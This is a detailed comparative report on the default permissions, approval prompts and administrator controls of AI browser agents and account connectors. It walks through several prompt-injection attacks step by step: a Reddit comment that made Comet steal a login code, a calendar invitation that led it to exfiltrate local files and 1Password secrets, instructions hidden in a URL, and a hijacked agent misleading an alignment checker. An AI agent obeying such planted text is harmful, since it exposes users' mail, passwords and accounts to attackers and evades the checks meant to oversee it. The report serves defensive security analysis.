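Cowork cannot use the browser until an administrator ticks "Allow Cowork to use the Microsoft Edge browser" in the Microsoft 365 admin centre. Each user also has a separate switch in Edge, which is off by default, according to Brink's *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork in Microsoft Edge on Windows 11*. From Edge 152, administrators can force that switch on or off. The user also has to accept a notice the first time Cowork needs the browser.

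After that, the two business agents differ sharply:

| | Browse with Copilot at work | Copilot Cowork in Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Limited preview | Generally available |
| Sites it can use once enabled | Only those on the agent's allowlist | Any site the employee can reach in Edge |
| Where it works | A visible, highlighted tab | A hidden tab |
| Before it changes something | Asks before final saving or submitting | Shows an approval card in the chat |
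| Existing DLP rules | Apply | Apply |

Cowork uses the employee's existing cookies and sessions. Microsoft presents this as a limit because the agent has no more access than the employee, but an employee's access is often very broad, and an attacker would want to use it. The hidden tab slightly increases the risk, because the employee follows the work through short messages such as "Opening Concur" and is less likely to notice something odd on the page. Cowork brings the tab forward only when it needs help, for instance with a CAPTCHA or an expired login.

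Nopanen (2026) tried the feature that August, while it was still in preview, and described the results in *Copilot Cowork browser use*. In one test, Cowork ran another agent through its web page, turned the output into a report and emailed it, all in one conversation. This is convenient, but it means text from a website can end up in the same context as the tools for sending company mail. In another test, Cowork once failed to find the right data source. Nopanen also found that browser tasks ran only while the user's Edge session was active, so Cowork could not browse on a schedule overnight.

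Administrators can see each browser task in their audit log. Microsoft says they can restrict where Cowork goes with the allowlists and blocklists that already control web browsing in Edge. It does not mention the separate list for Browse with Copilot, so a company that limited that agent to five sites should not expect Cowork to stay within them. Blocking a site through the general lists would also block it for employees. Few companies could do that with webmail or their payroll system, so DLP rules are the more practical control for those sites.

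## Perplexity Comet: consumer defaults and enterprise controls

The agent in Perplexity's Comet comes with the browser, works in any account the user has signed in to there, and can open any website that the user or an administrator has not blocked. In Edge for Business, by contrast, the agent can open only the sites an administrator has listed.

Perplexity uses two names for the AI in Comet. *Comet for Enterprise*, a help article by Morales (copy from June 2026), describes Comet Assistant as a reading companion in the sidebar and Comet Agent as the part that carries out tasks. Perplexity's instructions for administrators use "Comet Assistant" for both. That usage fits how Comet behaved in 2025, when a request to summarise a page could lead it to click and log in.

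### What a new user starts with

On first launch, users can import their history, settings, bookmarks and passwords from another browser, according to Tom's Guide's *Getting started with Comet*. Perplexity's consumer guide, Gomez's *Getting Started with Comet*, gave much the same list in October 2025 and did not mention cookies. As with Atlas, a new user therefore probably begins with no logged-in sessions but has the passwords to log in quickly. Chrome extensions don't transfer, so users who want a password manager's extension have to install it again.

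On a Mac, Comet also asks for access to the keychain, the system's password store, as many Chromium browsers do. It uses the keychain to protect saved passwords, payment details, tokens for connected services, and data for Comet Intelligence, a feature that searches the user's browsing history to answer questions. Gomez presents this feature as one of Comet's main attractions. In June 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's Chrome extension asked for permission each time it used history.

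The agent also has wide access to tabs. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a side panel that works on any web page and can access page content and browsing history. Morales adds that it keeps track of several tabs at once. Perplexity does not seem to set a limit like Chrome's ten shared tabs or Edge's current window, or to offer a logged-out mode like Atlas's. Users can also connect Gmail, which lets the assistant answer questions about their email and calendar.

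Comet blocks advertisements and trackers by default. People usually want this for speed and privacy, but it probably also keeps the model from reading instructions hidden in advertisements.

### When Comet asks first

For its first few months, Comet seems to have rarely asked users for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, gave it the highest autonomy rating of any product covered. The survey's entry on the browser, *Comet*, reports no occasion when the agent paused for approval. Users could watch a running record of the agent's actions and stop it at any time.

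Perplexity added approval prompts to Comet in November 2025. Comet then had to ask the user before clicking links, filling in forms or extracting data from a page, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025). ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* reports that it also had to ask before logging in to an account or completing a purchase. The AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, still described an agent without such prompts, so its observations probably predate the change.

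According to AlternativeTo, an approval in Comet lasts for the rest of the task. It seems to cover every site Comet visits during that task, whereas ChatGPT asks for approval on each new website. Someone who lets Comet compare flight prices may therefore get no further prompt when it moves from an airline's site to one they have never heard of.

Comet also has an "Always Allow" option, which lets it act without asking for confirmation. It's unclear whether this covers logins and purchases. Morales says the agent "always checks with you" before important or sensitive actions, which can be true only if "Always Allow" doesn't cover those actions.

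Later in November, Perplexity gathered the consumer controls into a homepage panel called Privacy Snapshot. According to TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*, users can block the assistant on particular sites or turn off its web actions altogether. No sites are blocked by default, so the agent starts with access to sensitive sites such as the user's bank.

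### What leaves the computer

*Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser* reports that Perplexity keeps saved passwords and other account credentials on the user's device. Comet also stores browsing data, site permissions and download records locally, according to Perplexity's privacy policy as quoted by ConductAtlas. But Trail of Bits found that chat and agent sessions run on Perplexity's servers, so when a user asks for a summary of an email, the email can pass through those servers even if it isn't stored there.

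TechSpot says Comet reads this context only to complete the requested task, but Perplexity's own research suggests that some pages are kept longer. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on web pages that "a deployed browser agent" had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept every page that a classifier had flagged for possible injection, about 603,000 in all, plus a daily sample of others. They masked personal information and rewrote the pages before using them in a benchmark. The paper doesn't name the agent, but it is probably Comet, since several of the researchers work at Perplexity.

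This kind of collection is useful for security, and it is hard to see how else Perplexity could learn what real attacks look like. Still, a private page that the classifier flags could end up in a research collection. Perplexity deletes sensitive queries after 30 days, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (2025), but that may not cover the pages those queries concern.

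Perplexity makes a firmer promise to enterprise customers. Morales says that the company never logs their data or uses it to train models, and that its contracts prohibit outside model providers from retaining it.

### Comet for Enterprise: two places to block a site

Administrators of Comet for Enterprise control the agent from the Comet Setup screen in Perplexity's organisation settings. They control the browser separately, using ordinary Chromium policies applied through their company's device-management software.

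Morales, in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, describes two main switches for the agent. One lets it control the browser, and the other offers employees the "Always Allow" option. With "Always Allow" off, employees see a prompt every time they ask Comet to act. Administrators can also give any domain one of three permissions:

- **Browser Control**, under which the agent can view the site and act on it.
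- **Read Only**, under which the agent can view the site but not click or type.
- **No Access**, under which it can do neither.

In *My organization has restricted Comet*, Morales does not state whether the two switches are on or off by default. Both are probably on, because Morales describes turning either one off as a restriction that an organisation chooses to apply. If so, employees can use the agent on every site and stop it from asking for approval unless their company changes the settings.

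The domain permissions override the main switch. This lets a company build a strict allowlist by turning browser control off for everyone and then granting it on a few domains. But an administrator who uses only the main switch to turn the agent off during a security incident will leave it running on every domain that has its own Browser Control rule.

Comet accepts more than 500 Chromium policies. Morales says in *Comet Policies and Controls* that a company can reuse its Chrome policies by changing the product identifier in them. The policies cover areas such as extensions, bookmarks and blocked addresses, and most apply in the same way whether the agent or the employee clicks.

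Blocking a site for the browser and blocking it for the agent are therefore separate settings with different effects:

| Administrator's choice | Employee can open the site | Agent can read it | Agent can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the address by Chromium policy | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Set the domain to No Access | Yes | No | No |
| Set the domain to Read Only | Yes | Yes | No |
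| Turn off browser control, with no rule for the domain | Yes | Unclear | No |

A payroll site belongs in the second row because employees need it and the agent rarely does. Read Only would stop the agent from changing a salary on that site, but the agent could still copy the salary into a site where it has Browser Control.

A few Chromium policies limit the agent indirectly by shortening logged-in sessions. One makes a site's cookies expire when the browser closes, and another can clear all cookies after the computer has been idle for a set time. Both are off until an administrator configures them, and they log out the employee as well as the agent.

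Comet's agent controls apply to people using a Perplexity Enterprise account, while device management applies to the computer. An employee who signs in to Comet with a personal account may therefore avoid the agent controls. Turning off Comet access for the organisation doesn't prevent this, because it only blocks sign-in with the Enterprise account. A company that wants to keep Comet off its machines has to use its device-management software.

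Audit logs are also off by default. They are available only to organisations with at least 50 Enterprise Pro seats or one Enterprise Max seat, so a small firm on the cheaper Pro plan has no such record of what the agent did.

### A page summary that reached other accounts

Perplexity knew before launching Comet that asking it to summarize a page could expose private data. In April 2025, Trail of Bits tested the browser at Perplexity's request and built five exploits that each sent a user's Gmail messages to an attacker when the user asked for a summary of a malicious page. Several exploits directed the agent to an address on the attacker's site that redirected to Gmail, so the agent treated the private messages as part of the content it was supposed to process.

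One exploit worked only because the testers had misspelled some words. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. The agent could therefore resist some attacks, but not reliably. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

Comet launched on 9 July 2025, and on 25 July researchers at Brave reported a similar flaw. Brave was developing a competing agent, but its demonstration was specific enough for anyone to judge. As Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe it, a user opens a Reddit post and clicks the button to summarise it. A comment on the post contains instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. Comet then does the following without any further input:

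1. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
2. It goes to a variant of Perplexity's web address where the user is not logged in, and requests a one-time login code.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the code.
4. It posts the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker reads the reply and takes over the Perplexity account. The same-origin policy is no obstacle at any step.

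This was possible because Comet, by default, gave a summary request the same tools and logged-in sessions as a request to act, and posted publicly without asking the user. Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary reading, so that users can't start it by accident. They also want the browser to check each action against the user's request and to ask the user just before any sensitive step.

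Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and released a fix, which Brave found to be incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. After Brave published its findings on 20 August, further tests showed that similar attacks still worked, and Brave reported the problem again. Chaikin and Sahib do not describe the fixes, but several partial fixes so close together suggest that Perplexity was adjusting how the model handled hostile text and had not yet removed the model's access.

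The approval prompt introduced in November 2025 addresses the problem more directly. If a user asks only for a summary and Comet requests permission to start clicking, the user has good reason to be suspicious. Brave proposed a stricter measure, blocking all actions during summaries, but Perplexity's documentation doesn't show that it has adopted this.

The prompt would help less against CometJacking, an attack LayerX disclosed in 2025. According to Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025), the attacker puts instructions in a link, and Comet treats part of the web address as a request. The instructions direct the agent to its memory and connected services, such as email and calendar, instead of the web. A prompt triggered when the agent starts to click on a page might never appear.

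### A calendar invitation, local files and a password vault

On 3 March 2026, the security company Zenity (2026) disclosed a group of flaws it calls PleaseFix, including two that allow attacks on Comet. Zenity sells protection for AI agents and stands to gain from concern about their security, but Perplexity reproduced the file attack and rated it critical.

Both attacks begin with a calendar invitation. The visible part contains ordinary meeting details, and the hostile instructions sit below a long run of blank lines. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, it reads the whole invitation and treats the attacker's instructions as steps in accepting it.

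Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the first attack, in which the instructions lead Comet to the attacker's website and then to the files on the user's computer. Comet searches the folders, opens a file containing passwords and sends the contents to the attacker's server in a web address. In one run, Comet displayed a warning only after it had sent the file. When it worked in the background, it gave no warning.

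Comet inherited the default that caused the problem from ordinary browsers. Any browser can display local files when the user types an address beginning with "file://". This is safe enough as long as only a person can enter the address. Comet gave its agent the same ability and relied on the model to determine when the user's task called for it.

Perplexity responded on 23 January 2026 by adding code to Comet that prevents the agent from opening local file addresses, whatever the model decides. Users can still open them. Within days, Zenity found that the agent could still reach the files through the browser's command for viewing a page's source code. Perplexity released a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. Limits in code can have gaps, but developers can close a gap permanently once someone finds it, which is much harder to do with a model's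 judgement.

The second attack targets 1Password, a password manager whose extension Perplexity had promoted for Comet through a partnership in September 2025. Zenity Labs found that the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the browser in to the user's online vault, so Comet could open the vault, reveal a password and send it to the attacker in a web address. In a longer version of the attack, Comet changed the account password and collected the recovery details, which gave the attacker the whole vault. Multi-factor authentication would have prevented the takeover but not the theft of individual passwords.

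This attack was possible only because, by default, 1Password kept the vault open and Comet let its agent enter it without asking. According to Zenity, 1Password attributes the root cause to the way Comet runs its agent. 1Password has nevertheless added options, both off by default, to disable automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in a password.

By 13 February 2026, Perplexity had improved its detection of this kind of injection, made the agent stricter about asking before sensitive actions, and offered site blocking to protect vaults and similar sites. Zenity considers site blocking the strongest of the three changes, and blocking 1Password for the agent would have stopped the attack completely. But The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* points out that users have to set up site blocking themselves, while the file restriction is on for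 everyone. Perplexity could have blocked the agent from well-known password managers by default, and few users would have missed the access.

The task-wide approval is a weak defence here. Someone who asks Comet to accept a meeting expects it to click, so they will probably approve the request. If that approval lasts for the rest of the task, it may also cover the visit to the vault. A separate prompt for logging in might not appear, because the extension does the signing in. Protection therefore depends largely on whether Comet now classifies revealing a password as a sensitive action.

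### Perplexity's case for the design

When Perplexity introduced the November prompts, it compared Comet's pauses before logins and purchases to the judgement of a trusted human assistant who knows which decisions need checking, as The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reports. An assistant who asked before opening every website would be more trouble than help. On this view, wide access makes the agent worth using, and the user keeps control by approving the task, watching the record of actions and deciding on the important steps.

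The argument is partly persuasive. A Comet user who delegates a task involving six websites faces fewer prompts than a ChatGPT user would, and may be less likely to approve them out of habit. But the comparison with a human aide fails in the cases where attacks succeed. An aide summarising a discussion would not log in to the employer's email because a stranger in the comments said to. Perplexity's design gives the agent the access of a trusted aide before the agent has been shown to resist manipulation as well as one.

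Perplexity has argued that an assistant fetching pages for a user is acting just as a human assistant would, and so need not follow the rules that sites publish for automated visitors. The AI Agent Index cites reports that Comet identifies itself to sites in the same way as Chrome. If so, a bank that wanted extra confirmation for transfers by an agent would have trouble identifying them. Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet does not identify itself as an agent.

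Since Comet does not confine the agent to a few sites, its safety depends heavily on detecting hostile text before the agent acts on it. Chen and colleagues trained small detectors on pairs of pages that were identical except that one contained an injection. Their text detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless HTML pages, compared with 20.99% for GPT-5.5, a much larger general model. A low rate matters because people are unlikely to keep using a browser that stops at every fifth page. On the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format, the detector's rate rose to 7.40%.

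Some of the general models that Chen and colleagues tested could identify an injection when asked to look for one, yet followed the same injection while carrying out a task. The original injections worked on only a few per cent of tasks, but when Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker rewrite the failed ones using feedback from the target, its success rate averaged 78.79% across the agents tested. These agents ran in a test environment without all of Comet's defences, so the figure is not an estimate for Comet.

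Zenity Labs refined its invitation by sending it between two of its own Google accounts until Comet reliably followed its instructions. Real attackers can do much the same, and would then need only one attempt on a victim. Perplexity might notice the failed attempts, but the victim's copy of Comet would receive only the version that works.

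## Brave and Firefox: agents with less access

Comet's agent can use any account the user has signed in to. Brave's agent starts in a separate browser profile with no logins, so an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection has much less to steal. Mozilla was even more cautious, and until October 2026 none of Firefox's AI features could click or type on a web page.

### How Brave's agent starts

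Brave's agent, called AI browsing, is part of Leo, the browser's built-in assistant. Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) reported the first test that December, in Nightly, Brave's testing build. In May 2026 Brave extended the test to all its release channels, including the ordinary version most people use, but kept the feature off by default.

To use Brave's AI browsing, users have to enable it in brave://flags, a settings page for experimental features, restart the browser and then click an icon in Leo. Leo can suggest a browsing action during an ordinary chat, but Brave says Leo cannot start the agent without the user's consent.

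The agent then opens a new window in its own browser profile, a self-contained set of browser data like those that people sharing a computer use to keep their accounts apart. The agent's profile and the user's do not share cookies, logged-in sessions, caches or other site data. The browser's own code enforces this separation, so it should hold even if a hostile page takes complete control of the model.

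According to TechRadar's *Brave Leo AI review*, the ordinary Leo assistant stays in the user's regular profile and can read whatever page the user is viewing. This includes logged-in pages, though Leo does not click on them. Brave's agent can click on pages but has no logins.

A fresh AI browsing profile would have stopped the attack that Brave's researchers demonstrated on Comet, in which a Reddit comment led the agent to the user's Perplexity account and Gmail. The agent would have found a login page at both. It also could not have posted the stolen details on Reddit unless the user had signed in to Reddit in that profile.

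### Closed pages and the alignment checker

AI browsing cannot open certain pages, whatever the user asks:

- Brave's internal pages, such as its settings
- pages that do not use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection
- the Chrome Web Store, where Brave users get extensions
- sites flagged by Safe Browsing, a service that lists dangerous sites

These are sensible choices. An agent that could open the settings might weaken its own restrictions, and one that could install an extension might give an attacker lasting access to the browser. Anyone controlling the network could insert instructions into an unencrypted page.

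The agent can visit any other site without asking. Brave decided against a prompt for each site because, in its experience, repeated prompts with little information train people to ignore warnings. Brave asks for permission only when a second model, the alignment checker, flags an action.

The checker receives Brave's standing instructions, the user's request and the agent's response, and assesses whether the proposed action matches what the user wanted. Like Google's User Alignment Critic, it does not receive raw web content. It warns the user and lets them decide, whereas Google's critic can veto the action itself.

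Brave acknowledges that a hijacked agent could word its response to mislead the checker, for instance by describing an attacker's survey as a delivery calculator. Google's critic has the same weakness.

Users may catch what the checker misses, because the agent works in an open tab and they can pause it. The agent cannot delete the logs of its session. Brave also shows users anything Leo proposes to remember and lets them undo it, so that an injected instruction can't carry over unnoticed into later tasks.

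### Buying a printer cartridge

One task Brave suggests is comparing a product's price, including shipping, at Amazon, Best Buy and Walmart. This works well without a login because the agent can visit each shop and read the prices as an anonymous customer. It will miss any members' discounts, and it may need a postcode to work out the shipping.

The agent can also put the cheapest cartridge in a cart, but the user will probably see an empty cart when they open the shop in their usual window. Shops generally use a cookie to keep track of an anonymous visitor's cart, and that cookie is in the agent's profile. The easiest solution is to copy the link to the cartridge and buy it by hand.

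A malicious review could still do harm here by steering the agent towards a worse offer or getting it to reveal whatever the user typed in the request. It could not reach the user's past orders or the card saved in their Amazon account.

If the user instead asks the agent to reorder the cartridge they bought last spring, the agent stops at the sign-in page because the order history requires a login. The user can look up the model number and go back to the first task, or sign in to Amazon in the agent's profile.

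Signing in lets the agent finish the task, with the same authority over the account as any other agent would have. The login can outlast the task because Brave keeps the profile and its data after the window closes. The agent may still be able to use the Amazon account a month later, when the user asks it to research garden sheds.

Brave's decision to do without site prompts then looks less attractive. In an empty profile, there is little reason to interrupt the user each time the agent opens a new shop. If the user is logged in to Amazon, they would probably want to know that the agent had gone from a stranger's blog to their account while researching sheds. They will get a warning only if the checker flags the action.

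Adding an email account is particularly risky because other services send login codes and password resets to the inbox. An attacker who controls the agent could use these to get into accounts that the user never opened in that profile. Users who sign in to accounts can restore the isolation afterwards by clearing the profile's data or deleting the profile in Brave's settings, but they have to remember to do this themselves.

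### What Firefox's assistants can read

Brave's agent can take actions but starts without access to the user's accounts. One of Firefox's assistants can read the user's logged-in pages but can do very little with them.

The simpler assistant is a sidebar chatbot from a provider the user picks, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Mistral. Mozilla says in *Get started with Smart Window* that sidebar chatbots cannot see open tabs or browsing history. They can evidently receive a page when the user asks about it, since the one Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested could read a page's text.

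Smart Window, which Mozilla first announced as AI Window in November 2025, is an optional type of Firefox window with a built-in assistant. It requires a Mozilla account. The assistant automatically uses the page the user is viewing. It can also read tabs the user adds to the request and search the browsing history when asked. Mozilla says the assistant cannot access private windows, saved passwords, payment information, files on the computer or unread emails. It can presumably read an email the user has open on the screen, because that is a web page.

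In September 2026, Mozilla said Firefox's assistant could not click buttons, fill out forms, make purchases, sign in to sites or change browser settings. It could group and close tabs, and it could search the web through Exa, a search company, without asking first.

An injected instruction in such a system can distort a summary, but it has few ways to send data out or change anything in an account. According to Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private*, Firefox also labels a conversation that has taken in untrusted content or private data, and restricts certain actions based on that label. This design is promising because it does not require a model to recognise the attack, but Mozilla doesn't list the restricted actions.

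Smart Window can also keep "memories", short summaries of the user's interests. If the user turns this feature on, it can draw on browsing in ordinary Firefox windows as well as Smart Windows. Someone who opens a Smart Window only for shopping may be surprised that it has information about their other browsing. Mozilla processes the activity on its servers and stores the memories on the user's computer.

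### AI Controls and the first run

Mozilla introduced AI Controls in Firefox 148, which it began releasing on 24 February 2026. This settings page puts Firefox's AI features in one place, with a "Block AI enhancements" switch at the top. At launch it covered translations, image descriptions in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews and the sidebar chatbot. Mozilla has since added Smart Window.

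Each feature has three settings. "Available" means the user can see and use it, "Enabled" means the user has opted in, and "Blocked" means it is hidden and does not work. For example, someone can block everything except translations.

Two news reports conflict with Mozilla's own announcement about whether Firefox blocks AI features by default. Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026) reported that Firefox blocks them until users opt in, and heise online's *Firefox 148 brings central AI control and new web standards* reported that the blocking switch is on by default. Both are probably wrong, because Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* tells people who want no AI features to turn the switch on, which they wouldn't need to do if it were already on.

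A new user therefore probably sees some AI features offered, but no assistant reads their pages yet. The user first has to choose a provider for the chatbot, or open Smart Window and sign in.

The switch's main benefit is that it stays on through updates and also blocks AI features Mozilla has not yet released. None of the other products in this comparison has a documented promise like this. Anthropic, for example, changed how often Claude asks for approval without mentioning it in its release notes. The switch also affects extensions that use Firefox's own AI, but it may not stop an extension that connects to an outside model.

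### Firefox starts filling in forms

On 27 October 2026, Mozilla gave Smart Window its first ability to write on web pages. It can now fill out forms using information from the user's open tabs (Agarwal, 2026, *Firefox can now fill out boring forms and monitor websites for you*). It can also check chosen websites regularly and tell the user about changes. DoNews' *Firefox推出AI表单填写与网站监控新功能*, an automatically written news brief, adds that the form filler helps with open-ended questions and that users can monitor up to 15 things at once.

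If a user has a CV open in one tab and a job application form in another, Firefox could draft an answer about the user's experience. This saves tedious copying, but it also moves text from one site to another, which the same-origin policy prevents a page's scripts from doing.

A form designed to collect private information might not need hidden instructions. If it included a question about applicants' current employer and pay, and a payslip were open in another tab, the assistant might fill in the figures. The risk depends largely on which tabs Firefox uses and whether the user chooses them for each form.

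It is unclear whether the assistant can submit a form itself. Requiring the user to click "Submit" would prevent some mistakes. But a page's scripts can read text as soon as it appears in a field, so the user needs to check the answer before Firefox enters it.

### Where both products stand in late 2026

| | Brave AI browsing | Firefox sidebar chatbot | Firefox Smart Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Early testing in all release channels | Regular feature | Beta, mainly in the US and Canada |
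| At first run | Off, behind a flag | No provider chosen | Off until the user opens it and signs in |
| Access to the user's logged-in pages | None, unless the user signs in within the agent's profile | No access to open tabs; can receive a page on request | Current page, plus tabs and history the user asks about |
| Action on websites | Clicks, types and fills carts | None documented | Fills in forms |

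Brave may soon give its agent more ways to act. In August it was testing WebMCP, the proposed standard behind ChatGPT's site tools, in Nightly, according to *Brave browser is testing WebMCP* (Cubbins, 2026). The effect on security depends on where the tools run. In the isolated profile, the agent would use a shop's tool as an anonymous visitor. In the regular profile, the tool could act in the user's account, which would end Brave's separation between reading and acting.

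### The case for and against withholding logins

An agent with no logged-in sessions is safer because even if the model fails completely, the attacker gets no email, payslips or saved cards. This protection doesn't depend on the user noticing a warning. It also guards against the model's own mistakes, such as deleting messages, because the agent can't open the user's inbox. Brave lists a confused model as one of its two main risks, alongside malicious websites.

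Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who found Brave, Edge and Firefox more limited but more secure than their rivals in early 2026, think the most restrictive designs severely limit an agent's usefulness. The uses Brave suggests, such as comparing products, checking facts, finding promo codes and researching competitors, almost all involve public websites. A chatbot with web search can already do much of that. The agent's advantage is on sites where someone has to click through filters or fill a cart, but the errands people most want to hand over often involve email, calendars or work systems.

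Users who want those errands done can choose other products, which are getting cheaper. McNeal reports that Google's auto browse, which can use the sessions already open in Chrome, is no longer limited to the company's most expensive AI plans. If a Brave user gets tired of sign-in pages and moves to Chrome or Comet, Brave's isolation won't protect them during the task that matters most. They may be worse off than if Brave had offered safe access to a single account.

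The risk that people will switch to browsers with less restricted agents is real but easy to overstate. Many will be happy to let an agent do the research and then spend two minutes in their own account, and how many will switch is unknown. Loosening restrictions for fear of losing users would also justify weakening almost any safeguard that a competitor lacks. Employers can block the alternatives on work computers, but Brave and Mozilla cannot do that for people at home.

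A better compromise would be a login that lasts for one task. The user would sign in to Amazon, the agent would reorder the cartridge, and the browser would then delete the session. An attack during the task could still misuse that account, but not the user's email, and next month's research on sheds would start from an empty profile. Brave users can already do this by hand. Brave calls complete isolation the safest approach "for now", so it may eventually allow more access. Automatic deletion would be a good feature to build first.

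## Connected accounts: what a first grant allows

Brave withholds the user's logins from its agent, but a connector doesn't need a login in the browser. If someone has connected Gmail to ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers can fetch messages directly from Google's, using a permission they may have granted months earlier for a different task.

### From the consent screen to a stored token

Connectors between two companies generally use OAuth, so the vendor never learns the user's password for the connected account. Suppose a freelance translator wants ChatGPT to find invoices in her Gmail. Under OAuth's usual procedure, and the steps in OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, this happens:

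1. She selects Gmail in ChatGPT and clicks "Connect".
2. Her browser goes to Google's site, where she chooses an account and signs in.
3. Google shows a consent screen listing the services and permissions that ChatGPT wants.
4. She approves, and Google issues a temporary code to OpenAI.
5. OpenAI's servers exchange the code for an access token, a string of characters that Google accepts in place of a login.

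Access tokens typically expire after about an hour. A service that needs lasting access also gets a refresh token, which it stores and uses to get new access tokens without involving the user. OpenAI presumably keeps one for each connected Google account, since the translator doesn't have to sign in again for every request. The connector keeps working even if she signs out of Gmail in her browser.

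The permissions are broad. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT requests the gmail.modify scope, which Google describes as "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account". The scope excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. ChatGPT's calendar scope also allows more than reading, but its access to contacts is read-only.

The translator can't narrow this grant on Google's screen. If she leaves a permission unticked, ChatGPT shows a message that all of them are required. She can connect fewer Google apps, such as Gmail without Calendar, but OpenAI requires every permission for the apps she keeps. She only wants ChatGPT to read invoices, but any rule against sending mail has to come from OpenAI's own settings. If those settings fail, Google will still accept a request to send, because the token allows it.

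### Withdrawing access

She can end the connection from ChatGPT or from her Google account. In ChatGPT, she opens the app's settings and selects "Disconnect", which stops future access through that account. According to Google, her Google account shows which services a linked app has requested, its level of access and what it can do. If she removes the app there, Google refuses the token. This method is surer if she has lost access to her ChatGPT account or doesn't trust the vendor to delete the token.

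Choosing a stricter permission level in ChatGPT doesn't revoke any access granted at Google. Disconnecting the account doesn't delete what ChatGPT has already read. Old conversations, saved files and memories (details ChatGPT keeps for later chats) all remain. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can create new memories from connected information, although some sources prevent this. A detail from an invoice could therefore appear in a chat after the user has disconnected Gmail.

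An administrator can set up a synced index of company files in Google Drive, which can keep running for other authorised users after one employee disconnects. OpenAI warns that restricting live actions in an app may not restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from the index. It also says that an ordinary connection does not automatically create a personal index.

### Why blocking Gmail in the browser may not block the mailbox

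Suppose the translator wants to keep the agent out of her webmail, so she adds mail.google.com to the blocklist for ChatGPT's Chrome extension but leaves the Gmail connector in place. A week later, she opens a client's project portal and asks ChatGPT in the side chat whether the deadline there matches the one in the client's last email.

The agent reads the portal in a browser tab, then calls the connector. OpenAI's servers send Google's servers a request with the token attached and receive the email. Because no tab opens mail.google.com, the software that checks web addresses in the browser has nothing to block. The email is now in the model's context with the portal page, even though the blocklist worked as designed.

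An attacker could also exploit this by planting instructions on the portal that direct the agent to look up other clients' rates in the mailbox and enter them in the portal's comment box. The connector supplies the data, and the user has already approved the portal. Web searches could leak information too. OpenAI says searches may draw on information in the conversation, though some connected sources restrict external web access.

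The vendors' documentation is consistent with this explanation. OpenAI manages apps and browser access through separate groups of settings. Anthropic says its administrators' lists restrict which websites Claude may access, and it discusses connectors separately. A vendor could still add a rule that links the two, which a user can test by blocking Gmail in the browser agent's settings and then asking for the subject line of the latest email.

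Chrome's auto browse can also open Gmail as a website, even if the user never connected it. Keeping the agent out of a mailbox therefore requires both blocking the site and disconnecting the connector.

Data can also move from a connector to a website by design. In an example from Tabriz, someone who needs a flight to a conference has Gemini find an old email with the event details. Google warns that auto browse may use data from connected apps to complete a task and may share the user's information with the site it is using. An airline needs the traveller's name and dates, but the email thread might also discuss their salary.

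### OpenAI's four permission levels

As of late 2026, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels for connected apps. The available choices depend on the account and the app.

| Level | Reading information | Making changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow read actions | Does not ask | Asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | Does not ask if the action is low-risk | Does not ask if the action is low-risk; may ask or refuse if the risk is higher |
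| Allow all actions | Does not ask | Does not ask, for supported actions |

The default level is "Allow low-risk actions", unless a policy for the account, workspace, app or connection overrides it. At this level, ChatGPT can probably search the translator's mail without asking, but it should ask before sending a client a reply.

OpenAI lists sending a message, editing a file, changing sharing settings, buying something and sharing sensitive information among the actions that may need more review. That leaves few obviously low-risk changes, though labelling an email might be one. For most people, the default is therefore close to "Allow read actions". The main difference is that ChatGPT might pause for approval before reading something it classifies as sensitive, whereas "Allow read actions" lets it read without approval.

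Letting the agent read without asking is a convenient default, since few people would use a connector that prompted them before every search. But it also often lets an injected instruction bring private mail into the model's context without a prompt. The user then depends on a later check, when the agent tries to send the information somewhere. "Always ask" is the only level that prompts the user before every read, and it suits a sensitive mailbox that the user consults through ChatGPT once or twice a month.

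Each connected account can have its own level, so the translator could keep the default for her business address and choose "Always ask" for her personal one.

Some approval cards have an "Always allow" button, which lets ChatGPT repeat supported actions without asking again. OpenAI offers it only for eligible personal accounts that the user has explicitly connected. Members of managed workspaces don't get it as a lasting permission, and it isn't available for actions that need extra safety review. These rules are stricter than OpenAI's rules for browsing, where an administrator can let employees save "Always allow" approvals for websites.

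Even with the restriction, employees may not see prompts. The standard selectors for a whole account or workspace leave out "Allow all actions", but that option may be available for an individual app, and OpenAI notes that existing workspace policies can differ. An administrator could therefore have turned off an app's prompts for everyone, even if employees couldn't turn them off themselves.

### Two administrators for one connection

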